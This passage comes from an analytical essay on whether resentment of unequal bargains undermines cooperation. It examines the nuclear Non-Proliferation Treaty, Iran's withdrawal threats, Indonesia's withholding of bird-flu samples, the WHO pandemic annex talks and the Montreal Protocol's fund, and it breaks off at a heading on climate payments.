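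The main evidence against linkage is that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals substantially since the Cold War without a noticeable rise in support for non-proliferation. Knopf replies that other states care less about the number of weapons than about whether the nuclear powers intend to keep them forever. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because supporters can always say that a cut with no effect was the wrong signal. A fair test requires naming the signal in advance. Knopf did name one, American ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, but the Senate has still not approved it.

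Knopf also reasons that some linkage probably exists because neither side's arguments hold in every case. His example is India, whose elites often cite China's nuclear weapons as a reason for needing their own. This link between one state's weapons and another's depends on fear, and would exist even if India thought the treaty fair.

Better evidence that the disarmament promise matters comes from 1995, when members had to decide whether to keep the treaty beyond its first 25 years and made it permanent. Reif (2013) finds it hard to imagine that they would have done so if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm, which suggests that the promise helped to win support. The decision also shows how much inequality the other members would accept, because they gave up their power to let the treaty lapse and got no deadline for disarmament in return.

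Reif also cites a bipartisan commission of the US Congress, which in 2009 doubted that American nuclear cuts would influence North Korea or Iran but thought they might influence whether other countries supported non-proliferation. If so, the link between disarmament and non-proliferation is strongest among states that are unlikely to build a bomb but whose votes and cooperation help stop others from building one.

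A vote in September 2026 offers a rough test of whether resentment of the unequal bargain weakens enforcement. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Davenport and Rostampour (2026) in the magazine Arms Control Today. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most of the 23 votes must have come from states without them. Those states helped enforce the treaty less than four months after a review conference at which the nuclear powers had resisted new commitments to disarm. Some of the eight abstentions may reflect resentment, but Russia and China, which can veto Security Council action, are among the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

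### India and North Korea

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as one of the treaty's recognised nuclear powers, and it never joined. Indian officials have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, used the phrase in the title of an essay defending India's 1998 nuclear tests.

The grievance explains India's refusal to join better than its decision to build a bomb. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, four years before the treaty opened for signature. India therefore had a reason to want the bomb before the treaty existed. The two motives are hard to separate after that, because the rule India considered an insult would also have left it without nuclear weapons beside a nuclear-armed rival.

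Other countries help to separate the effect of grievance from that of security threats. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa also complain that the nuclear powers have failed to disarm, but they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have no nuclear weapons. None of them has a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour. South Africa even dismantled a small arsenal before joining on the same unequal terms as other non-nuclear states.

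North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but must explain what they are and give three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that one more day's notice was enough. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff 2026) calls the withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

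North Korea blamed its withdrawal from the treaty on American hostility, a complaint about security rather than the five powers' privileges. This may have been insincere, since Article X gives any state that wants to leave and build a bomb a reason to say it is threatened. Either way, slow disarmament was at most a minor cause of the withdrawal.

### The ban treaty as an outlet

In 2017, states frustrated by slow disarmament adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, reports that 101 states have signed or joined the treaty (Parke 2026, *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*). Members agreed to challenge the "dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence", the belief that nuclear weapons keep the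 peace by frightening enemies.

All the ban treaty's members also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Rodríguez Acosta (2026) points out in Arms Control Today. They have used the ban treaty to protest against the Non-Proliferation Treaty without leaving it. This may even have made the older treaty more secure, by giving aggrieved states an alternative to withdrawing or blocking its meetings.

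The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members equally, has about half as many participants as the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. This fits Posner and Weisbach's International Paretianism, the principle that a treaty must leave every state that joins better off by its own judgment, because the nuclear powers evidently do not think that disarming would do so for them. Members of the ban treaty agreed to help communities damaged by nuclear testing but postponed setting up a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Because the countries that carried out the tests are not members, most of the money would have to come from states that did no damage, which would make it more like aid than compensation for past harm.

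### Three failed reviews

Members have failed to agree on a document at each of the last three reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Review | Final dispute | Who would not accept the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, with Britain and Canada |
| 2022 | References to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia had occupied | Russia |
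| 2026 | Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it | The United States or Iran, depending on the wording |

Members adopt these documents by consensus, so any of them can block agreement. The states that complain most about slow disarmament did not cause the final deadlock in any of the three years, although the laboratory results suggest that states that resent the nuclear powers should be most likely to refuse under this rule.

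The 2015 dispute had the clearest grievance behind it. Arab states had accepted the permanent extension of the treaty in 1995 partly in return for a resolution supporting a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Twenty years later, the zone still did not exist. But the United States rejected the text. According to Meier (2026), also in Arms Control Today, the proposed conference would have addressed the position of Israel, an American partner that has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. The subject was on the agenda because of the broken promise, but the review ended because the United States wanted to protect a partner. In 2022 Russia was protecting itself from criticism of its invasion of Ukraine.

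The 1985 review conference shows that slow disarmament need not prevent consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that nuclear arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. Members still agreed on a document, because the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their differences and worked for one. This suggests that anger at the size of the arsenals does not decide the outcome of these meetings.

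### What the nuclear powers removed in 2026

The quarrel between Iran and the United States drew most of the attention in 2026, but the draft had already lost much of its disarmament content. The Arms Control Association reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, even though they disagreed about much else.

The UN's comparison of the first and last drafts lists many deletions, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The last draft also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. When the other members agreed to make the treaty permanent, their main worry was that it would give the five this entitlement.

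Smaller changes in wording also mattered. In 2010 members expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) shows how this became "the use" in the third draft of 2026 and "nuclear war" in the fourth, which could imply that limited use is less objectionable. Mexico accused the drafters of trying to "trivialise" nuclear use. But the nuclear powers lost at least one argument, when supporters of the test ban defeated an American attempt to remove language supporting it.

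If Iran and the United States had reached a compromise, the aggrieved states might well have accepted another weak text, even with these deletions. The American delegation said it would have accepted the final draft, and six disarmament-minded states, including Ireland and Egypt, complained afterwards that they had been more flexible than the nuclear powers. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, gave some support to the view that the deletions caused the failure and Iran was only the excuse when he said that the nuclear powers were "not ready to make progress on disarmament" even if the Iranian dispute had been settled. But states can agree on a document without making progress on disarmament.

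The deletions may have mattered indirectly. Elbahtimy's account of the final day, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), describes widespread indifference to the weakened draft among states that usually defend the treaty. Viet could have put the draft forward and forced the last objector to reject it in public, but he decided against this, saying he wanted to stay neutral. More enthusiastic supporters might have pressed him, or the two opponents, harder.

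The unequal bargain therefore probably did more to weaken the 2026 document than to prevent it. The privileged states weakened it by using their bargaining power to avoid new duties. John Zadrozny, the American delegate, put his government's view of the bargain bluntly when he said the treaty "is called the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the conference that nuclear powers are wrong to assume that other states will keep their promises if the nuclear powers do not keep theirs. The treaty's membership record does not yet support her prediction, but it could still prove right, because members have little recent experience of a world without any limits on American and Russian arsenals.

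### Iran's threats to leave

Iran is the member most likely to test that prediction. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty since June 2025, usually just after an attack or a diplomatic defeat.

| Date | What had just happened | Step towards leaving |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel had begun bombing Iran | The foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill |
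| September 2025 | UN sanctions had returned | A parliamentary committee drafted a bill |
| November 2025 | The IAEA board had passed a critical resolution | Officials considered withdrawal but made no decision |
| March 2026 | The United States and Israel had attacked again | A member of parliament introduced a bill |
| September 2026 | The IAEA board had reported Iran to the Security Council | Members of parliament proposed another urgent bill |

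The entries for 2025 come from Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025), Adnkronos' *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal* (2025) and Iran International. Flatoff describes the March 2026 bill, and John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) describes the one that followed in September.

The attacks also ended normal inspections. The United States joined Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Davenport and Rostampour report that Iran has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but has kept them out of the bombed ones. The agency therefore cannot confirm what happened to the nuclear material there. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the attacks had made safe access impossible. President Masoud Pezeshkian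 said in September 2026 that Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement.

Support for leaving the NPT grew in the autumn. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), published by Iranian state media, reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, joined the calls to reconsider membership. On 23 November the Russian magazine Profile reported that the bills were registered in parliament and that a senior member, Ebrahim Azizi, thought deputies were willing to pass them (Tserkovny 2026). If parliament passes one, the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, can still veto it. If the council approves it, Iran would have to give three months' notice before withdrawing.

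### Grievance or security?

Iran's anger at the attacks is different from anger at the treaty's unequal terms. At the 2026 review, Iran's delegate did accuse the nuclear powers of violating Article VI. But the bills followed attacks, sanctions and IAEA decisions, and decades of slow disarmament had not produced them.

Some of the threats look like bargaining. In September 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) lists his conditions for ending the war: an end to the fighting, the release of frozen Iranian money and the lifting of a naval blockade. They did not include an apology or disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Threatening to leave is useful to Iran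 only while it remains a member, which may help to explain why withdrawal bills keep returning but none has become law.

Iran has security reasons both to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to stay in it. Inspectors' reports can help an enemy choose targets, and membership did not protect Iran from attack, but leaving without a bomb could invite another one. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, said in September that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that merely debating the idea in parliament could harm Iran, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026). A government that felt no resentment could make the same argument. Melnikova (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Russia and China do not favour withdrawal, so Iran would also risk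 losing their support by leaving.

Iran's demand that the review document condemn the attacks is harder to classify. It could show that Iran valued acknowledgement for its own sake, as Parks and Roberts's theory suggests. But a document that named Iran without condemning the attacks could also have helped Iran's enemies justify bombing it again.

Iran's next steps could help separate these motives. If it stays in the treaty after getting money and safety but no apology, resentment was probably not decisive. If it leaves after getting both and does not try to build a bomb, resentment would be the best explanation. Leaving and then building a bomb, as North Korea did, would suggest that security was the motive. So far Iran has done none of these things. Davenport and Rostampour found no sign in the autumn of 2026 that it was digging out its buried nuclear material or had decided to make a weapon.

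The attacks may also influence other countries. Sethi and Samudra expect states without nuclear weapons to reconsider their security as nuclear-armed states become more willing to use force against them. A government could conclude from Iran's experience that inspections offer no protection, even if it has no complaint about the treaty. Alternatively, a government that fears attack might decide it is safer to stay much further from a bomb than Iran, which had stockpiled uranium enriched almost to weapons grade.

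## Have quarrels over vaccines reduced the sharing of dangerous viruses?

In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's influenza laboratories, after learning that a company was using one to develop a vaccine. This is the clearest case of a state withholding cooperation from a system it considered unfair. Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths from H5N1 than any other country, and many governments feared that the virus would start to spread easily between people.

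### Indonesia's refusal

For about 50 years, countries had given flu viruses without charge to WHO's network of laboratories, which tracked how the viruses were changing and chose strains for vaccines. Manufacturers typically made 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of them for people in developed countries, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007).

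In 2006 a journalist told Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, that an Australian company was trying to make a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe 2010) notes that WHO's guidelines barred laboratories from passing samples outside its network without the supplying country's consent. Indonesia could therefore complain that a rule had been broken. It could also complain of an unequal outcome, because companies later offered it the new vaccines at commercial prices, which it said it could not afford for more than 220 million people. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses.

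Indonesia, the worst-affected country, withheld virus samples for most of 2007. Without them, WHO could not track how the virus was changing there, and manufacturers could not update their vaccines against the Indonesian strain, which was more virulent than others. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but the dispute continued for years.

Indonesia may not have broken any law. When it stopped sharing virus samples, no treaty required countries to share them. New International Health Regulations came into force in June 2007 and obliged states to give WHO "public health information", but states disagreed about whether this included viruses. The American delegation argued that it did.

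### Wounded pride and bargaining power

In her book about the dispute, Supari was unusually frank about her motives. In 2005 she had tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients and found that rich countries with no human cases had bought up the supply, which she wrote left "a deep wound in my heart". She also wrote that she was happy when scientists confirmed that the Indonesian strain was especially virulent, because it meant "bargaining power!"

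In February 2007 WHO offered Indonesia a laboratory upgrade and, by Supari's account, as much vaccine as it needed. She refused because she did not want to depend on charity. She wanted other states to accept that countries supplying viruses have a right to share in the benefits. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which sets out Indonesia's position, also emphasises a country's sovereignty over its biological materials.

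This looks like the refusal that Parks and Roberts's theory predicts, since Supari turned down a generous side payment over how the givers described it. But a minister who felt no resentment might also have refused, because a donor can stop giving after one emergency, while a right to vaccines would cover every later outbreak. Indonesia also wanted a commercial deal. Fidler (2007), in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*, describes its plan to let a drug company use the samples to develop a vaccine for Indonesia. It evidently objected to being left out of the profits and protection, since it was willing to let a company use its viruses on better terms.

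The timing also suggests bargaining. Rich countries had received most of the world's flu vaccine for decades while poorer ones went on sharing viruses. Elbe argues that Western fear of a pandemic made Indonesia's samples valuable, which gave the country leverage. But the discovery that a company was using an Indonesian virus came at about the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much was due to this new grievance and how much to the new leverage.

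Supari also mistrusted the United States. She accused it of diverting samples to develop biological weapons, and wanted to evict an American navy laboratory from Indonesia. Elbe suspects she also worried that the laboratory might weaken her bargaining position by sending viruses abroad. Some Indonesian officials thought she was using the dispute to distract attention from political failures at home.

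Indonesia took a risk by refusing to share virus samples, because outside scientists could no longer help it monitor a virus that was killing its people. But it could expect a better offer, unlike a player in the ultimatum game.

### The 2011 settlement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. They agreed to put the sharing of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits from using them. Under benefit-sharing, those who use a shared resource give part of the gains to those who supplied it.

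Under the framework, a vaccine manufacturer that receives these viruses signs a contract with WHO. It must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line and reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, and WHO spends much of it preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

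The framework has raised money for laboratories and training, and WHO has contracts for roughly a tenth of the vaccine that manufacturers would produce in a future flu pandemic. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether WHO would get the doses. The contracts bind companies, but a government can still stop exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

The settlement gave countries like Indonesia a rule and a share of the benefits, but did not compensate them for past vaccine inequality. This suggests that the aggrieved states cared more about future terms than about redress. However, the rule also recognised what Supari had called a right, so it could satisfy their pride as well as their interests.

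The framework covers only influenza, and its contracts apply when a company receives a physical virus. Companies can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence alone, as they did for COVID-19 after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020. A country that supplies sequences has less leverage than Indonesia had, because anyone can copy a sequence.

### Did COVID-19 make countries less willing to share?

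Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines in advance. In early 2021, poorer countries could not get enough doses even for their health workers. At the end of that year, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The drug industry's international federation says the main obstacles to access in health emergencies have been financing, regulation and delivery, not supply, but this does not fit the shortage of early 2021 well.

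The memory of unequal access to vaccines has affected diplomacy. In May 2026, Namibia's delegate told WHO members that developing countries had buried their dead "while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere", according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. In July, Caribbean states also complained that after countries had promptly shared the virus and its sequences, small islands were at the end of the queue because they had little purchasing power.

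There is much less evidence that countries have withheld viruses because of these quarrels. When Ebola broke out in 2026, a team led by Ugandan scientists put the first genetic sequence on a public database called Pathoplexus. Others could analyse it immediately for public health purposes, but the team kept the right to publish first. It lifted this restriction after its own article appeared, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume*. The restriction protected scientific credit and had no stated link to vaccines.

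The *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) from IFPMA, the industry federation, describes "a clear shift away from open access systems" in recent outbreaks. IFPMA has an interest in the issue because its members benefit from free access to viruses. Even if the shift is real, anger over COVID-19 may not have caused it. *Data, disease and diplomacy* mentions that governments may also withhold information because they fear economic damage or blame for starting a pandemic. Some restrictions predate COVID-19, such as the Brazilian laws on genetic resources that delayed the sharing of Zika virus samples in 2016.

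A better test would compare how long countries took to share virus sequences from new outbreaks before and after 2021, and check whether delays grew most in the countries that had waited longest for vaccines. For now, the effect of COVID-19 is easier to see in the commitments countries refuse to make than in refusals to share viruses.

### An agreement that no state can sign

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its most concrete promise is that manufacturers will make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them during a pandemic. They would donate half and sell the rest at affordable prices. The promise depends on manufacturers signing contracts with WHO, and the agreement left the rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

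States cannot sign the agreement until they have settled the annex, a requirement that Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) calls "an uncommon feature in international law". Sixty countries must then join before it takes effect. This arrangement gives developing countries leverage, because rich countries would have less reason to make concessions if states could ratify first and settle benefits later. But it also allows a quarrel over the annex to hold up the rest of the agreement. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained in September 2026 that the annex was keeping the whole agreement "hostage" (quoted by Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

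Negotiators were supposed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In March, African states rejected a new draft, partly because their ambassadors had not had time to consult their governments. *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that one of the co-chairs asked Namibia whether it mistrusted the process. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that more time would not change fundamental positions. On 22 May, the Assembly nevertheless extended the talks until May 2027.

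Tedros may have been too pessimistic. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the ninth round, in November 2026, though there was still no agreement (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March.

### Who has to commit first?

Two proposals have dominated the talks since July 2026: a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They differ on where data should be kept, who may use them and when users must promise to share benefits.

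| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are stored | Databases that each country chooses, preferably national ones | Databases that WHO recognises |
| Who can use them | Registered users who accept the terms | Registered users, or anyone if the supplying country allows it |
| When a manufacturer signs a benefit contract | Before getting access | Before access, later or not at all, as the supplying country chooses |
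| Can countries share outside the system? | No, access is only through the system | Yes |

Under the federated model, researchers would normally analyse sequences inside a secure system and take away only the results. Critics fear this would slow research in an emergency. The Africa Group replies that a European system for human genetic data works similarly across 22 countries and can answer queries in about 5 to 30 minutes, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*.

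The EU wants a system that drug companies will join and that does not discourage research. Its slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), give the supplying country three options. Green lets users have a virus without promising benefits, orange requires a promise to sign a contract later, and red requires a signed contract first. The EU argues that this leaves each country free to insist on a contract, and that a stricter system might fail to attract the companies whose products countries want.

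The freedom to insist on terms may help a country little if other countries do not insist. If ten countries detect the same virus and nine choose red, a company can get it from the tenth, which chose green, and owe the others nothing. Responders in the experiment by Güth and colleagues undercut one another similarly. Brazil lost leverage in 2016, when Zika reached Puerto Rico and American researchers no longer needed Brazilian samples (*Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*). Developing countries therefore have a practical reason to want one rule for everybody, whether or not they resent the past.

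They also fear being cheated. Once a country has published a sequence, it cannot take it back, so it has to trust companies to share the benefits later. Pakistan's delegate said in November that countries will share quickly and confidently "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Under the federated model, companies would have to commit first. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about a similar question of timing in 1946.

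Rich countries fear that others will hide outbreaks, and many want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous virus. Other states want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. One developing-country delegate said their side could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak. This account comes from Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' demands.

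### Resentment, bargaining or both

Developing countries are withholding agreement to a treaty, and they mostly want specific things in return: contracts, doses, technology and a way of tracing who uses their data. They have not made an apology for COVID-19 a condition. UN members have already expressed regret. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the July draft of a declaration that the General Assembly adopted that autumn, expresses deep concern about the inequities that hindered access to COVID-19 products. This required no sacrifice from rich countries, and negotiators still had not settled the annex in November. Parks and Roberts's standard implies that an acknowledgement without sacrifice would not have been enough.

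Bargaining and mistrust therefore explain most of the behaviour, but resentment probably affects how much these countries demand. In November 2026 Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, said that no country wants its response to a pandemic "to depend on charity". Nearly 20 years earlier, Supari gave almost the same reason for rejecting free vaccine. Zampetti has called the dispute ideological and also criticised developing countries' approach as "transactional". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a government can want vaccines and also want to receive them as a right.

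A proposal from Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, could help show whether states mainly want doses or recognition of their sovereignty over viruses. Governments would require any company that sells pandemic products in their country to have a contract with WHO, however it obtained the virus. If enough large markets took part, this could deliver the same 20 per cent without tying it to the sharing of samples. States that mainly want doses should be willing to accept it. If some rejected it because it did not recognise their sovereignty, that would be better evidence that they value recognition for its own sake.

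### The American grievance

Rich states can also feel that health cooperation treats them unfairly. On the same day in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and the Paris climate agreement. In the WHO order, he complained of "unfairly onerous payments" and compared them with those of China, which has a much larger population but paid far less. He also criticised WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its alleged lack of political independence. The withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

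Whether the complaint about China is fair depends on whether countries should pay according to income or population. WHO bases its compulsory dues mainly on national income, and the American share was 22 per cent. Most of the money the United States gave WHO was voluntary, so it could have saved a great deal without leaving. Cost alone therefore does not explain the decision to leave, which also freed the government from rules and negotiations it disliked.

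The United States has since offered African countries health aid through bilateral agreements, seeking rapid access to samples and outbreak data in return. Many governments have signed. Kenya did so in December 2025, but its High Court soon suspended the part on sharing health data. In February 2026 Zimbabwe ended talks on a deal worth $367 million, objecting that it would have to share biological samples and data without any guarantee of access to the resulting medicines.

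Zimbabwe's decision was closer to rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game than Indonesia's was, because Zimbabwe gave up money and had less reason to expect a better proposal. But its relations with Washington were already poor, and it may have thought the samples were worth more than the aid. The agreements other African governments signed suggest many will share viruses for money even while their negotiators in Geneva demand guaranteed benefits. These deals could weaken the Africa Group's position, because a company that obtains a virus through the United States may not need a contract with WHO.

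### What delay costs

The delay in finishing the annex has probably done little harm in the outbreaks of 2026 so far. Even if negotiators had finished on time in May, 60 countries would still have needed to join before the agreement took effect. The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) argues for finishing the annex, citing an outbreak of hantavirus and the Ebola outbreak that WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

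The larger risk is that a pandemic arrives before the agreement takes effect. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic each year, and that manufacturers would make 5 billion doses in the pandemic's first year. The 20 per cent share would give WHO 1 billion doses if every manufacturer took part. If a weak annex attracted the makers of only half the doses, WHO could expect 500 million doses in a pandemic, or an average of 10 million for each year the agreement was in force.

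Now suppose that another year of talks would produce a stronger annex that covered the makers of 80 per cent of doses and raised the average to 16 million a year. Waiting would lose 10 million in the first year, but by the end of the third year the total would be 32 million, against 30 million under the weaker annex. A government that expects the treaty to last for decades could therefore hold out for better terms even if it felt no resentment, as Fearon's theory predicts.

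The EU says strict terms would drive companies away. If it is right, and the annex that took another year covered the makers of only 40 per cent of doses, the average would be 8 million a year, and developing countries would have waited for a worse result.

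## Does paying poorer states secure their cooperation?

Poorer states want a guaranteed share of vaccines from the pandemic agreement. They have mostly wanted money from the ozone and climate treaties, and rich states have promised it in both. Large developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, after its members agreed to pay them, and have since helped phase out nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone. Nearly every state has joined the climate treaties too, but members have quarrelled over payments for more than 30 years.

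### Why China and India joined the ozone treaty

When negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Pfluger (2010) explains in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts but only a vague promise of help. China and India stayed out and insisted that rich countries pay all of the two countries' extra costs of complying.

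China and India had considerable leverage. They used few CFCs, but had 35 per cent of the world's population and fast-growing demand for refrigerators. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Forecasts suggested that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the Montreal Protocol's rules.

In London in 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund and to transfer substitute technologies to developing countries. Pfluger mentions a long debate over the wording of the funding proposal. The amended treaty says the fund is "without prejudice" to arrangements for other environmental problems, so donors were already guarding against a precedent a few months before talks on a climate treaty began.

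China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. China's motives were mostly commercial, since its exporters wanted the new technology and access to foreign markets. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* calls access to the fund a major reason for China's decision to join.

India had a stronger grievance. Its officials thought that rich countries had caused the problem and should solve it. They feared "green imperialism", in which India would depend on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make. Many Indian firms that used CFCs were small and barely profitable. Pfluger concludes that India joined because the money, the technology and the threat of trade penalties outweighed these objections, some of which it still held when it signed.

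India's decision shows that a state can accept a deal without giving up its grievance. It is harder to tell how much the money influenced that decision. Suppose joining would leave a country $100 million worse off. A payment of $100 million would make it indifferent between joining and staying out. If staying out would also cost it $60 million in lost trade, it would need only $40 million. India was offered money and faced a trade penalty at the same time, so nobody knows whether either would have worked alone.

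### How the fund works

The fund pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", the difference between what it spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of equipment that works without CFCs, and would otherwise have spent $2 million on ordinary equipment, the fund can pay $1 million. Rich countries split the cost in proportion to their UN budget contributions, which depend mainly on national income. Every three years an expert panel estimates how much money developing countries will need in order to comply, and members then negotiate a total.

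A committee of seven developing and seven rich states decides how to spend the money. If its members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) recounts that at its third meeting the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies carrying out the projects, because the plans were confusing and overlapped.

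The treaty also protects developing countries that do not receive enough finance or technology. Such a country can give notice that it cannot comply for this reason, and members must then consider its case before starting any proceedings against it.

The Multilateral Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, and members allowed for up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. The budgets it lists for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. By official figures, developing countries received more than 20 times that total in climate finance in 2024 alone.

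Donors also had to learn which kinds of payment worked. The fund at first paid China project by project, which left loopholes. For example, one factory could be paid to convert while another expanded. The fund later paid for whole industries, which closed the main loopholes and was far more effective, according to the study of China's compliance.

The treaty's members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These substitutes for CFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the 198 members have ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all have met their first targets and that HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023.

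### Why ozone was easier

The fund could be small because the problem was cheap to solve. DeSombre notes that substitutes cost far less than many had predicted. Some of the main CFC manufacturers, including the American company DuPont, developed the substitutes themselves and stood to gain from a worldwide ban, whereas oil and coal companies have no such simple replacement to sell. American firms also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

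The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made staying out expensive. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty to stop manufacturers from moving to those countries, as the Centre for Public Impact explains in *The Montreal Protocol*. Governments could enforce these rules fairly easily because few factories made the chemicals. Restricting trade in everything made by burning fossil fuels would be much harder.

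Paying countries to join also carried a risk. In 2000 DeSombre was still unsure whether large developing countries would refuse to phase out the chemicals, and attributed this risk to how the treaty had attracted them. A state that has been paid once to cooperate may threaten to stop unless it is paid again. China and India did not carry out such a threat, perhaps because their industries had already switched to substitutes and had little reason to go back.

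Under the later Kigali Amendment, China accepted a freeze on HFCs from 2024, while India and several other hot countries obtained one from 2028. Differences between Chinese and Indian industry probably explain the four-year gap better than resentment does, since both countries had made similar complaints about rich countries.

### Who has to pay for climate action?

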